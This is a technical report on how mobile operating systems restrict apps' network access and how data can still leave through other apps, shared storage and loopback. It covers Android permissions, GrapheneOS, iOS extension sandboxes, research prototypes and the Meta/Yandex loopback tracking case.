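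Some VMs need the network but should reach it by a single route. Whonix, a system that sends traffic through the Tor anonymity network, runs a workstation VM that can connect only to a second VM, the gateway. If the gateway is not running, the workstation has nothing to connect to. *Dev Leak Tests*, a page on the Whonix wiki, describes how the developers check for leaks by sending traffic that the gateway should block. One test comes from Mike Perry, who had found a leak in another system that redirected traffic through a proxy. These tests can detect stray packets but not data that leaves through a shared folder or the clipboard, because the host then sends the packets.

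## Android's network permission and requests made through other apps

Android has run every app in its own sandbox since its first release in 2008. It also requires developers to request a permission named INTERNET in the app's manifest before the app can access the network. A notes app without this permission can't open a network connection, but it can still have another app send its data. Android's developers acknowledge this in their description of INTERNET, where they write that "this permission is not required to send data to the internet" because the browser and other apps can send it.

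Android's INTERNET permission controls whether an app may create network sockets. An app without it may still be able to send data through another app, depending on which requests that app accepts and from whom.

### How Android checks the permission

Linux separates people who share a computer by giving each a user ID. Android, which uses the Linux kernel, gives each app a user ID instead, so the kernel keeps apps apart much as it would people. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues describe this design as it stood in the early 2010s in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*. For most permissions, a monitor in Android's system software checks an app whenever it requests something protected, such as the user's contacts. The INTERNET permission is one of a few exceptions. Android maps it to a Linux group, and the kernel enforces it.

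The kernel checks the group when an app tries to create an internet socket. If the app lacks the permission, it can't create the socket. A process in an empty network namespace can create one but has no route for its traffic. The check also applies to loopback connections because they use the same kind of socket. An app with INTERNET may contact any server, since the check does not consider destinations.

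In Android's early years, users installing an app saw a list of its permissions and had to accept them all or cancel. The list included the INTERNET permission because Android classed it as "dangerous" at the time. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, it has been a "normal" permission, which the system grants at installation without asking. Standard Android gives users no setting to revoke it, so whether an app can use the network depends almost entirely on whether its developer requested the permission.

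The kernel checks only sockets that the app itself creates. Some system services use the network on behalf of apps and need their own check. For example, an app can give Android's download manager a web address, and the download manager fetches the file in a separate process with its own user ID. The kernel checks only the download manager, which has network access. To stop apps from bypassing the restriction this way, the download manager requires its callers to hold the INTERNET permission.

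This check is reliable because Binder, Android's main IPC system, gives the recipient of a message the sender's user ID, which the sender can't fake. Any app could make the same check, but its developer has to think of it and has little reason to, because the app works just as well without it.

### Permission re-delegation

In 2011, Felt, Wang and colleagues measured in *Permission Re-Delegation* how often apps with a permission were open to such requests from apps without it. This is a phone version of Hardy's confused deputy, with the app that has the permission as the deputy.

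Android apps send each other requests in messages called intents. A developer can open components to other apps, including activities, which are screens, and services and broadcast receivers, which can work in the background. The developer can also require a component's callers to hold a certain permission. Felt and colleagues examined only services and receivers because they were looking for deputies that a requester could use without the user noticing.

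The study covered 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. An app counted as at risk if it held a relevant permission and had a service or receiver open to any caller. This was true of 320 apps, or 37 percent, including 11 of the 16 core apps. Some apps check their callers while running, which the manifest doesn't show, but only one of 50 randomly chosen apps with open components did so to protect a service or receiver.

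An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, because its open component may do nothing that needs the permission. To find real vulnerabilities, the researchers disassembled the core apps that were at risk and searched their function calls for paths from an open component to a protected operation. They then built test apps to try the paths, and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the core apps. For example, an app without permissions could get the Settings app to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off. The tracing tool could not follow every kind of call, so the true number was probably higher. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

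These attacks changed settings or set off alarms rather than sending private data. *Exploiting common Intent vulnerabilities in Android applications* (Casteel, Derby and Wilson, 2012), a class report by MIT students, gives limited evidence about the network permission itself. The students collected 382 popular free apps by searching for keywords such as "camera" and "contacts". Of these, 319 declared the INTERNET permission, and the students' tool flagged 97 for exposing it to other apps. Only 7 of the 97 would load any web address that another app gave them.

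The sample was not random and the tool missed some paths, so the exact share means little. Still, the drop from 97 to 7 is a reason not to treat Felt and colleagues' 37 percent as a rate of exploitable faults. However, a restricted program needs only one deputy, and every phone already had one in Android's own browser. Casteel and colleagues found that the browser also loaded any address it received, and they built a diary app without permissions that used it to send entries to a website.

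### One call through IPC Inspection

Felt and colleagues wanted a remedy that would work even if the deputy's developer did nothing. Their proposal, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from an app with fewer. Let old(A) and new(A) be the permissions that app A holds before and after a message arrives. When a requester R sends a deputy D a message, the deputy is left with

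new(D) = old(D) ∩ old(R).

The deputy keeps only the permissions that both apps had, and the requester's permissions don't change.

Suppose a notes app has only the storage permission, and a mail app has the storage, contacts and INTERNET permissions. The user taps a button in the notes app to send a note by email.

1. The notes app sends the mail app an intent that contains the note.
2. Android starts a second instance of the mail app to handle the intent. Its permissions are {storage, contacts, INTERNET} ∩ {storage} = {storage}.
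3. The user presses "send". The second instance tries to open a connection and fails, because it no longer has INTERNET.
4. The mail window that the user already had open keeps all three permissions and works as before.

Going through a third app doesn't restore network access. If the notes app calls a helper that holds the storage and INTERNET permissions, the helper keeps only the storage permission, and so does any app it calls next. This is close to Lampson's transitivity rule, with the system determining at each call how far to confine the called program.

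IPC Inspection blocks the leak, but it also blocks an email that the user wanted to send. Felt and colleagues describe the same problem in a real app, Blackmoon File Browser, which had only a storage permission and relied on Gmail to share files. Under IPC Inspection, its developer would have to request INTERNET as well. They consider this reasonable given what the app does. But it is worse for a user who wants the file browser to stay offline, because the app could then contact any server at any time, whereas before it could send a file only through a mail window that the user saw.

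Other apps would have similar trouble. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that served a particular beer, used a separate app to scan barcodes and would have needed the camera permission. Felt and colleagues found that 11 of 20 randomly chosen apps deliberately offered functions to other apps, used such functions, or both, so their developers might have had to make changes. As an alternative, the researchers proposed, but didn't build, a system prompt that asks the user to lend the requesting app the missing permission for a single call.

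Some apps, such as a background music player, can't have two instances. Each message from a less privileged app then reduces the only instance's permissions until that instance exits, so any app could disable the player by sending it messages. IPC Inspection therefore lets an app refuse messages from callers that lack certain permissions.

IPC Inspection explicitly does not aim to prevent data leaks. Its largest gap for a network rule is that an app keeps all its permissions when it receives a reply to its own request. A sync app with INTERNET can therefore request the latest note from the notes app and upload it. The designers exempted replies on purpose, because otherwise Beer Cloud would have lost its location permission as soon as the scanner returned a barcode, and could no longer have searched for nearby bars. Apps can also get around the rule through a shared file, because no message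 passes between the app that writes it and the app that reads it.

The Android prototype recorded the reduced permissions in the package manager, the system service that tracks what each app may do. But the kernel checks the INTERNET permission by group membership, so to cut off the mail app in the example, Android would also have to start the app's second instance outside the kernel's network group.

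### Quire and the call chain

Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues at Rice University published a different solution, *Quire*, the same year. When one app calls a second, which then calls a system service, Android normally identifies only the second app to the service. *Quire* changes Android's IPC so that each call carries the list of apps that led to it. If an app without the location permission gets a map app to request the phone's position, the location service receives both names and refuses because one of the apps lacks the permission.

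An app could add false names to the list of earlier callers, but extra names can only reduce what the call is allowed to do. Passing the list along added only about 70 microseconds to a call between two apps and about a millisecond to a chain of ten.

Quire differs from IPC Inspection mainly in how it treats an app that offers a function on purpose. IPC Inspection takes INTERNET away from the mail app whatever its developer intended. Quire lets the mail app drop the notes app from the list of callers and act on its own authority, so emailing a note still works. However, this leaves the decision to each deputy's developer. A browser designed to open links for every app would drop the caller's name.

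Quire also controls network access less strictly than location access. It includes a system service that makes network requests and attaches the list, so the server can see which apps took part. But apps can still open ordinary sockets, and the kernel then checks only the permission of the app that opens the socket. Unless the browser checks the list itself, Quire will not stop it from sending the notes app's data.

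Neither design tries to stop two apps that work together. Felt and colleagues point out that a colluding app can save a request and carry it out later with its full permissions, and Dietz and colleagues also exclude malicious deputies. Bugiel and colleagues addressed this harder case. One of their examples is Soundcomber, a pair of apps, one able to record calls and the other with the INTERNET permission. Together they could capture a credit card number the user spoke on the phone and send it out.

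Bugiel and colleagues' system keeps a graph like the one for the notes app in the first part of this report, with apps, files and sockets as nodes. Before allowing a new connection between two apps, it checks whether this would create a combination its policy forbids, such as access to recorded calls together with INTERNET. It also controls files and local sockets in the kernel, because a monitor that only checks intents would miss them. In tests with 50 popular apps and 25 students, it detected all the attacks from four earlier papers, including Soundcomber. But catching previously unseen routes requires a coarse policy, which also blocks harmless apps from communicating. The researchers made the strictness adjustable because they found no single setting that suited every use.

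### What apps did in practice

These papers mostly concern attacks that researchers built themselves. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, instead looked for apps in Google's store that were already getting around permissions. The apps they caught could use the network but sent data they had no permission to read. The study did not test the INTERNET permission.

The researchers automatically ran more than 88,000 apps on a modified version of Android that recorded which protected data each app accessed, and they decrypted the apps' network traffic. They compared what each app sent with what its permissions allowed, focusing on location and on identifiers that can be used to track a phone. When an app sent data its permissions didn't allow, they reverse-engineered it to find out how it had obtained the data, then searched the whole collection for the same code.

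| Data sent without permission | Kind of path | Apps seen using it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's IMEI, a permanent serial number | a file in shared storage, left by an app that had permission | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's network hardware address | a system interface that did not check the permission | 42, later revised to 711 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's hardware address, which can reveal location | a system file that any app could read | 5 | 355 |
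| Past locations | data embedded in the user's photos | 1 (Shutterfly) | not counted |

Only the IMEI reached the network through cooperation between apps. Two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, supplied code libraries that other developers built into their apps. If an app with one of these libraries had permission to read the IMEI, the library saved it to the memory card, where the same library in other apps could find it. Reardon and colleagues call this a covert channel, though Lampson would have called it a storage channel.

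The count of 13 apps out of 88,000 is a minimum. The researchers expected to miss some cases because many apps disguise what they send in ways the researchers could not decode. An app that has private data but no network access could use the same kind of path, leaving the data in shared storage for an app with the INTERNET permission to pick up. IPC Inspection and Quire would both miss this because the two apps never exchange a message. The apps' developers don't have to know each other. They only have to include the same library, perhaps one that displays advertisements.

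The researchers found this partly by accident. They had assumed that Android's permissions worked, and were checking the mismatches expecting to find bugs in their own software. They reported the results to Google and the US Federal Trade Commission, and Google paid them a bug bounty.

### GrapheneOS's Network toggle

GrapheneOS, a version of Android for Google's Pixel phones with additional security and privacy protections, gives users a network switch that standard Android lacks. According to GrapheneOS's *Features overview*, the Network toggle lets the user grant or withdraw the existing INTERNET permission for each app and adds a second layer of enforcement. The toggle is on by default so that apps keep working, but the user can turn it off when confirming an installation, before the app first runs.

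Turning off the INTERNET permission for the notes app prevents it from opening internet sockets, including those for loopback, because the kernel refuses them. System services that check for the permission, such as the download manager, also refuse the app's requests. Its calls to another app's component fail too if that app's developer has required callers to hold the permission.

GrapheneOS also makes the network appear to be down. It reports no connection when the app checks for one, returns connection errors instead of permission errors, and doesn't run scheduled jobs that need the network. It does this for compatibility, because developers can count on standard Android granting INTERNET when they request it, and an app may crash if the system refuses. Almost every phone app, however, has to handle a lost connection.

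A firewall can also block the notes app's own connections, but when the download manager fetches a file for the app, the firewall attributes the traffic to the download manager. A reply on GrapheneOS's forum gave this problem as the reason for the Network toggle, after a user named stwy wanted a firewall for individual apps. Stwy objected that some apps, such as those that control a television or play films from a server in the house, need only the home network. The toggle has no allowlist, so an app that may contact the television may also contact any server on the internet.

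### Checking apps and cooperating apps

GrapheneOS describes its network toggle as blocking "both direct and indirect access" to the network, but its developers seem to have said something quite different on their forum. In the thread *in what extent can apps communicate with each other?*, vvf69107 asked whether a Google app with its network access turned off could still send data through Google's Play services. A reply that appears to come from the project's own account said the toggle's purpose is "not to be a data exfiltration toggle" and advised users to assume that apps in the same profile can share all their data and permissions.

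The two statements are consistent because one covers apps that check their callers and the other covers apps that cooperate with them. The toggle blocks indirect access through apps that are "marked appropriately", meaning that their developers have declared that callers need the network permission. An app that cooperates with the caller to pass on its data won't require this permission, so the toggle doesn't block that path.

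| What the notes app does with the toggle off | What checks for the permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an internet socket | the kernel | blocked |
| Gives the download manager an address | the download manager | blocked |
| Calls a component that requires INTERNET | Android, before it delivers the request | blocked |
| Gives an address to a browser that accepts links from any app | nothing | the address reaches the server |
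| Sends a note to a cooperating app that has network access | nothing | the note can leave |
| Saves a file in shared storage | nothing | the note can leave if an app with network access reads the file |

The browser has the same effect here as a cooperating app, although its makers mean no harm. They could require calling apps to hold the INTERNET permission, but then links in offline apps would stop working. GrapheneOS's browser, Vanadium, has an option to open links from other apps in Incognito mode. This keeps the user's usual cookies out of the request, but the server still receives the URL and any data in it.

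GrapheneOS says communication between apps requires "mutual consent", meaning one app has to send a message and the other has to accept it. The forum reply adds that an app may accept messages because of a mistake in its code, as Felt and colleagues found in Android's core apps. The reply therefore advises users to decide what data to give an app as if its network access were on.

The toggle is still useful against most apps. If a notes app tries to upload statistics through an ordinary analytics library, the toggle blocks the upload, because the library opens its own connection and doesn't send the data through another app. To get around the toggle, an app needs another program on the same phone that will send the data, and its developer must have written code to look for one. Reardon and colleagues found such code in real apps, but not in many.

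### Profiles and limits for individual apps

A stronger restriction is to put the notes app in a user profile with no other app that could make network requests for it. Android lets one phone have several user profiles, each with its own apps, data and encryption keys. Apps can't see or send messages to apps in another profile. GrapheneOS raises the limit on additional profiles from 4 to 32, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends them to anyone who wants to keep separate identities on one phone. The Network toggle applies to each profile separately, so the same app can be online in one and offline in another. The toggle also covers loopback, so an app with it turned off can't use loopback to communicate with another profile.

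If the user moves the notes app to its own profile, turns off its network access and disables the browser there, the app can no longer pass an address to a browser or a note to a cooperating app. The user doesn't need to know which apps would have cooperated, much as a virtual machine removes most routes to the host's programs without anyone having to list them. The protection lasts only as long as the profile contains no apps with network access. GrapheneOS helps maintain this by letting the phone's owner prevent new installations in a profile.

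Keeping the notes app in a separate profile is less convenient. The user has to get a note into another profile to email it, and has to turn on notification forwarding to see the app's reminders while using another profile. Forwarding is off by default, and it copies the text of each notification into a profile where other apps may be online.

For people who don't want to keep switching profiles, GrapheneOS's developers have proposed App Communication Scopes, a feature that would limit IPC for individual apps. Users would choose which apps within a profile can communicate with each other. This would give them some of the control that Bugiel and colleagues built into their system, without requiring anyone to write a policy in advance.

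Much would depend on the defaults, because no one will review all 780 pairs that forty apps form. But cutting off a restricted program only requires removing the arrows that start at it. For the notes app, that leaves at most 39 arrows to decide on, and a sensible default would be to refuse each one until the user needs it.

Even if messages between apps were limited, an app could still pass data through shared storage, where standard Android lets apps create files without any storage permission. GrapheneOS can block this with Storage Scopes, which restricts the apps that would read those files. A restricted app sees only its own files and those the user has picked. If every app with network access in the profile is restricted this way, none of them can read the files the notes app leaves in shared storage unless the user selects them.

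Some apps can't work under strict limits. Stwy argued that a keyboard should never have network access, however much the user trusts it, because it handles everything the user types. But a keyboard has to put text into other apps, including the browser and the mail app, so blocking it from communicating with them would make it useless. The user therefore has to trust it not to add text of its own.

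## Phone components that may read private data but not send it

Apple has kept third-party iPhone keyboards off the network by default since it first allowed them in 2014. Such a keyboard is an extension, a separate program packaged inside an ordinary app. According to Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS*, the keyboard's sandbox blocks both network access and "services that perform network operations on behalf of a process". Android's INTERNET permission covers much less, because it leaves each app's developer to decide whether the app will send data for other apps.

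Apple puts similar sandboxes around other extensions that read private data, and Google built its own version for some Android features. These components do narrow jobs and need few other programs, so it is much easier to stop them from sending data out through another program than it is to stop an ordinary app.

### Keyboards without open access

A keyboard can read whatever the user types with it and some of the text around the cursor. It also gets a word list that includes names from the user's address book. According to Apple's *App Extension Programming Guide*, iOS switches to its own keyboard for passwords and phone-number fields, and an app, such as a banking app, can block custom keyboards altogether.

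The containing app is the most obvious route for sending this data out, because it comes from the same developer and can use the network like any iPhone app. iOS therefore doesn't let the keyboard share a folder with that app or access files outside its own folder. The keyboard also can't use iCloud, "directly or indirectly". Apple assures developers that these limits prevent keystrokes from reaching them or anyone else. As on Android, the keyboard could still insert its own text into a browser or mail app, though the user can see it appear.

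A developer who needs more can request open access. If the user agrees, the keyboard runs in the ordinary app sandbox, where it can send what the user types to a server for better predictions or let the user edit its word list in the containing app. Editing the word list requires a folder shared with the containing app, which could upload anything the keyboard left there, so it makes sense that Apple grants the folder and network access together. However, SecuRing's *Third-party iPhone keyboards vs your iOS application security* reports that iOS has at times let keyboards gain open access without asking the user.

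### Message filters and spam reports

A message filter looks for unwanted texts from unknown senders. iOS gives it the sender's number and the message but withholds the recipient's number, according to Apple's 2017 slides, *Filtering Unwanted Messages with Identity Lookup*. Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* (2025) warns users that the messages a filter receives may include verification codes from banks.

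Some message filters need a server to classify a message but can't contact it themselves, so they pass the message to iOS, which queries the server. A reply in *Can an iOS Message Filter App Extension write data to a shared app container?* quotes Apple's documentation on this and adds that the filter can't write to a folder it shares with its containing app.

So the text of a message can leave the phone and reach the filter's developer. The restriction mainly hides the recipient's identity. Malwarebytes, which makes such a filter, explains that iOS sends it the sender and the body but nothing about the recipient, so the company can't connect a message with a name or an Apple ID. However, the text itself can identify the recipient, for example if it opens with their full name.

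The limits prevent developers from offering some modest features. In *ILMessage Filter Extension*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks whether a filter may keep a count so that the containing app can display "12 messages blocked since your last check-in". If the filter can set that number freely, it can use it to pass private data to an app with network access. A six-digit bank code, for example, is one of a million possibilities, or about 20 bits, so it could fit in a single counter. iOS could keep the count itself, but the filter would still influence it by choosing which messages to block.

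The extension for reporting spam has even tighter limits. It can't write to the shared folder, and iOS deletes the extension's own folder each time it finishes, as Apple engineer Kevin Elliott explains in *Can I save data to an App Group container from a ILClassificationRequest classifier?*. The developer who asked wanted to improve a filter on the phone, and found it odd that he could send reports to a server but not save them locally. Elliott replied that when message data leaves the phone, the best protection is to stop the extension from building up a set of messages it could link together. He suggested that Apple might one day let an extension store data if it gave up all network access, but he didn't promise this.

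### Content filters that see all traffic

A content filter controls which connections a phone may make, for example to block certain websites. It has to inspect traffic and download up-to-date rules from a server. Apple's *NEFilterProvider* divides these jobs between two extensions. The data provider can read all the network content on the phone, but its sandbox blocks network access, IPC and writing to disk. The control provider can download rules but doesn't receive the traffic.

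The two work together as follows, according to Apple's *NEFilterDataProvider*:

1. An app opens a connection, and iOS passes it to the data provider.
2. The data provider allows it, blocks it, or asks to see more of its content.
3. If the rules don't cover the connection, the data provider tells iOS that it needs more information.
4. iOS asks the control provider for new rules, which the control provider downloads and saves where the data provider can read them.

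The data provider can read the shared folder but not write to it, so it can receive rules without passing traffic data out. In *Can't create outbound TCP connection from NEFilterDataProvider*, an Apple engineer gave this as the purpose of the split when replying to ben, whose filter had failed to connect to a server. Elliott, differing slightly from the documentation, writes that the data provider may save files in its own folder, but that nothing else can read them.

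Two small signals still leave the data provider. One is the request for new rules. The other is a string that the data provider can have added to a web page's address so that the site returns a "safe" version. How much information either signal could carry depends on how tightly iOS fixes its format.

Apple also limits which phones can run content filters. In *NEFilterDataProvider activation on consumer iOS*, an Apple engineer tells a developer that these limits are by design and suggests a newer kind of filter that checks web addresses. Apple said in 2025 that this filter uses private information retrieval, which lets a phone look up an entry in a server's database without the server learning which entry it was.

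| Extension | Private data it can read | Access to the network | What it can share with its containing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard without open access | typing, except in password and phone-number fields | none | no shared files |
| Message filter | sender and text of messages from unknown senders | iOS sends queries to the developer's server | no files it can write |
| Spam-reporting extension | messages and calls the user reports | the system's own reporting | no files it can write |
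| Content filter: data provider on iPhone | all traffic | none | no files it can write |
| Content filter: control provider | no traffic | yes | rules, in a shared folder |

### Android's Private Compute Core

Google faced the same problem with features that process what is on the screen or what the microphone picks up. *Android Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's solution, an isolated part of Android that hosts such features. These include Live Caption, which captions any audio the phone plays, Now Playing, which recognises music playing nearby, and Smart Reply, which suggests replies to messages.

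These features belong to a closed-source Google package called Android System Intelligence. It has permission to access text messages, the call log, contacts, the microphone and precise location. It has had no INTERNET permission since Android 12.

Android also lets System Intelligence set up inter-process communication, in either direction, only with packages on a fixed list, apart from Android's standard interfaces. In 2022 the list contained the system's stores of contacts, media and telephone data, the system user interface, and one service for network requests. The browser wasn't on the list, so System Intelligence couldn't pass a web address to the browser as the notes app can.

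The network service, Private Compute Services, is a separate package with published source code. It has no general function for sending text to an address, and instead offers three specific ones:

- Federated learning and analytics bring a computation to the phone, run it on local data and return the result. A protocol called Secure Aggregation combines results from many phones, perhaps thousands, so that Google's server sees only the total.
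- Private information retrieval, which Apple's newer filter also uses, fetches items from a server.
- A download-only connection fetches machine-learning models from a list fixed in advance.

For Smart Reply, System Intelligence reads the conversation on the screen and drafts some answers. These have to appear on the keyboard, which may have network access, so Android lets System Intelligence draw them inside the keyboard's window without letting the keyboard read them. The keyboard receives a suggestion only when the user taps it.

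A narrower leak is possible because the keyboard can tell how many suggestions are on display. If the list kept shrinking to match each letter the user typed, a keyboard could use those counts to guess the hidden text. To prevent this, Google's engineers made System Intelligence stop filtering after a few keystrokes.

This description dates from September 2022 and covers Android 12, so the list of permitted packages may differ on a current phone. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) still cites it, alongside Private AI Compute, a system Google announced in November 2025 that processes data on Google's servers. For any feature that uses Private AI Compute, the limits on the phone matter less than what those servers can do with the data.

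### What the designs have in common

Apple and Google use nearly the same design. They satisfy Lampson's transitivity rule by letting a restricted component call only a few programs, all of which the platform owner wrote or chose. The component's requests have a fixed format that leaves little or no room for its own text. If it can save files, no program with network access can read them.

Most apps could not work under these limits. The notes app couldn't open a link, email a note, save a document for another app or sync with a laptop. Even a keyboard loses features its users might want. The design also requires the platform owner to build a safe interface for every outside function, and Apple and Google have done this for only a few kinds of component.

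### P-Box and consent for each flow

In *P-Box*, Becker, Breuer and Hollick (2026) try to extend the idea to ordinary Android apps. In a 2022 study that they cite, 98.7 percent of these apps had the INTERNET permission, so keeping whole apps offline would help few users. P-Box instead divides an app. The main process keeps its network access but can't read permission-protected data, such as contacts or location. To use that data, the app starts a separate sandbox, which runs the app's own code under the system's control.

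The sandbox doesn't return its result to the app. The system stores the result and gives the app a handle, a reference that the app can pass to another sandbox but can't open. Each handle carries tags that name the permissions behind it. If T is the set of tags on a handle and P is the set of permissions a sandbox holds, the sandbox can open the handle only if

T ⊆ P.

Under a second rule, if P contains both a source, such as location, and a sink, such as the internet or the calendar, the user must have approved the flow from that source to that sink. The tags work much like Denning's labels, and some recent designs for AI agents track data in a similar way.

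Becker and colleagues illustrate this with a photo editor that can work on the user's pictures but not share them online. They did not build the editor, but under their rules it would work like this:

1. The editor starts a sandbox with access to photos. Android shows no prompt, because the photos can't leave the sandbox.
2. The sandbox opens a photo, applies the edits and draws the result on the screen. The main process can't read that part of the screen.
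3. The sandbox finishes, and the editor receives a handle tagged with the photo permission.
4. The main process sends a crash report to the developer's server. It can't include the photo, because it can't open the handle.
5. The editor offers to share the photo online. It needs a sandbox with both photo and internet access, so Android asks whether the app may send photos to the internet. If the user refuses, the system won't start the sandbox.

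Saving the edited photo where other apps can read it is also a flow to a sink and needs separate consent from the user. Once it is saved there, P-Box no longer controls the photo, and another app could upload it. The user's consent to an upload also doesn't limit where the photo can be sent.

The prototype runs on Android 15. To test compatibility, the researchers moved an existing voice recorder to P-Box, changing 18 files, adding 955 lines and removing 1,014. The modified recorder can save recordings but not upload them, even if a later version adds network access for advertising. A map app needed only about a dozen changed lines with a compatibility library, but the library returns the location to the main process once the user agrees, so the app gets about the same access as it has today.

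Starting a full sandbox took about 112 milliseconds and 120 MB of memory, and a simpler type took 73 milliseconds and 105 MB. To estimate the load in daily use, Becker and colleagues recorded the permission checks of five popular apps, including Signal and Duolingo, and started a new sandbox for each check. Memory use mostly stayed below 500 MB but peaked at 6 GB, half the test phone's memory. The test was deliberately a worst case, because one request often triggers several checks and a real app could reuse a sandbox.

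P-Box would also rule out some useful functions or require consent for them. A map can show the user's position without a consent prompt only if the user has already downloaded the area, because fetching the map around the current position would reveal that position. Finding the opening hours of a nearby shop requires sending at least an approximate location.

The P-Box prototype doesn't address covert channels. This matters more than it does for Apple's extensions, because P-Box skips the usual permission prompt when private data stays in a sandbox. An app that could signal out of its sandbox, for instance through timing, could leak that data without asking the user for permission, which standard Android requires.

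Only Google or Apple could impose such a change on developers, and Google recently gave up on a smaller one, the SDK Runtime, which put advertising code in a sandbox separate from the app. Google is removing it from Android and cites low adoption as one reason.

### What outsiders can check

Android lets outsiders check more than iOS does. Anyone can confirm on a phone that System Intelligence lacks the INTERNET permission, and can read the published code of Private Compute Services. Google's compatibility rules also forbid other manufacturers from giving that permission to packages in the same system roles.

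The remaining gaps are in the closed code. For federated analytics, the published code contains the policy on how features may use data, but Marchiori and colleagues write that closed code inside the Private Compute Core enforces it. An outsider also has to confirm that the package on the phone was built from the published source, and their paper describes no way to do so.

Outsiders mostly have to test how Apple's extensions behave. The developers on Apple's forum found that a connection failed and that a file wouldn't save. This confirms the documentation in those two cases but can't show that every other path is closed. The documentation can also be misleading. The Apple engineer who answered ben wrote that the strict sandbox for content filters exists only on iOS and that Apple hadn't updated its pages. Those pages still list macOS as a supported system and describe the strict sandbox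 without an exception.

Some newer features are limited at least partly by contract. Apple's *Accessory Notifications* describes how an iPhone can forward notifications to another company's device, such as a watch, through that company's extensions. MacRumors' *Apple Sets Privacy Rules for Third-Party Access to Live Activities and Notifications* (2026) reports that new licence terms for this appeared in March 2026. According to 9to5Mac, they forbid developers to pass the content to any other app, or to any device except the one the user chose. A contract can deter a company that expects Apple to notice a breach, but it doesn't block the transfer, which the user probably wouldn't notice.

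## Loopback connections between apps

Two apps on the same device can exchange data over loopback if one listens on a port of 127.0.0.1 and the other connects to it. The kernel delivers the data inside the device, so it never reaches the Wi-Fi or mobile connection. A firewall on the home router can't detect it, and a VPN generally can't either, since a VPN encrypts traffic leaving the device and sends it through another server. If the listening app has network access, it can forward whatever it receives, and a firewall will attribute that traffic to the listening app.

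Whether a restricted program can use loopback depends on how the restriction works. An Android app without the INTERNET permission can't, because that permission covers loopback too. But many firewall apps for phones work as a VPN and filter only the traffic that would leave the device. If the user blocks a notes app with one of these, it can still send its notes to a sync app that listens on loopback.

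A listening app also has little ability to check which app is connecting to it. Android's Binder identifies the sender of each message, but a TCP connection over loopback gives the listener only an address and a port number.

Disabling loopback entirely would break many programs that use it to connect to themselves. smcv (2024) explains in a mailing-list post that bubblewrap sets up a private loopback even when it cuts a program off from the network, presumably for this reason. Phones, however, have generally let all apps share one loopback.

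### The default block on Windows

By default, Windows blocks loopback connections between an AppContainer app and other programs on the same computer, even if the app is allowed to use the internet. The app can still connect to itself. Developers often need the blocked connections, for instance to test an app against a web server on their own machine, so Windows keeps a list of exempt apps that developers can edit with a command-line tool. Microsoft intends the list for development, not for apps that customers install.

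Two apps can also name each other in their manifests, one as the sender and the other as the receiver. This adds one arrow to the graph from the first part of this report. An exemption is much broader because it lets an app reach any program listening on the machine, so it adds an arrow from that app to every listener.

The block covers only apps that run in an AppContainer. Ordinary Windows programs can still connect to one another over loopback.

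### How Meta and Yandex used loopback

Android had no comparable rule in June 2025. That month, IMDEA Networks (2025), a research institute in Madrid, announced that it and two universities had found Android apps from Meta and the Russian company Yandex listening on loopback for data from websites. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The data came from scripts that website owners add to their pages, Meta Pixel for advertising and Yandex Metrica for visitor statistics. Meta Pixel stores an identifier in a cookie that belongs to the site, so the same person has a different identifier on each site. These identifiers alone don't tell Meta that one person visited two sites, or who that person is. But the Facebook app knows which account is logged in, and Meta used loopback to connect the two:

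1. The user opens the Facebook or Instagram app, which starts listening on loopback and continues in the background.
2. The user visits a website with Meta Pixel in an ordinary browser.
3. The script sends Meta's servers the site's identifier, the address of the page and what the user did there, such as adding something to a shopping cart.
4. The script also sends the identifier to the app over loopback.
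5. The app sends the identifier to Meta's servers, where Meta can match it to the account.

Meta could still make the match even if the user cleared all cookies or browsed in Incognito mode, because the app supplied the account each time.

Yandex's data flowed the other way, from the app to the browser. Its script contacted a Yandex app over loopback, and the app replied with encrypted identifiers for the phone, including the advertising ID that Android gives each device. The script then sent the reply to Yandex's servers. So the browser carried the app's data out, just as it could carry the notes app's data in a web address. A firewall that blocked only the app's own connections would not stop such a transfer if the app already had the port number to listen on. Yandex's apps got theirs from a server when they started.

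In this case, two large companies built working loopback paths between programs that browsers and Android were supposed to keep apart, and outsiders took a long time to notice. The programs were all online, so the case doesn't show anyone defeating a network ban. Vlummens and colleagues also used test apps to show that the path worked between Android's work and personal profiles, and with a VPN switched on.

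### What the researchers measured

This kind of tracking is hard to find because it requires the right website and the right app on the same phone. Vlummens and colleagues studied 100,000 popular sites and 5,000 popular free Android apps, which make 500 million pairs. They couldn't test them all, so they began with the websites.

An automated browser visited the sites from New York and Frankfurt while posing as an Android phone, a Windows computer or an iPhone. It accepted cookies when a site asked, waited ten seconds and recorded any attempt to contact loopback. Each run reached 92 to 96 percent of the sites. The researchers then opened pages that contained the scripts on real Android phones and monitored which apps responded. They learned what Yandex's replies contained by reading the data inside the apps before it was encrypted.

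The crawls found two main types of connection. Meta used WebRTC, a browser technology for direct connections such as video calls, while Yandex used ordinary web requests.

| Crawl | Sites using WebRTC on loopback: US / EU | Sites using web requests on loopback: US / EU |
|---|---|---|
| Android, April 2025 | 17,368 / 15,819 | 1,379 / 1,327 |
| Windows, May 2025 | 385 / 349 | 109 / 106 |
| Android, June 2025, after the disclosure | 437 / 369 | 247 / 262 |
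| iPhone, June 2025, after the disclosure | 498 / 422 | 220 / 250 |

In April, Meta accounted for about 99 percent of the WebRTC cases and Yandex for about 95 percent of the web requests. More than one in six of the 100,000 sites contacted loopback when the visitor appeared to have an Android phone and an American address. These counts are minimums, because the crawler opened only the home page of each site and some sites probably recognised it as a bot. Across the web, an estimated 5.8 million sites use Meta Pixel and 3 million use Yandex Metrica.

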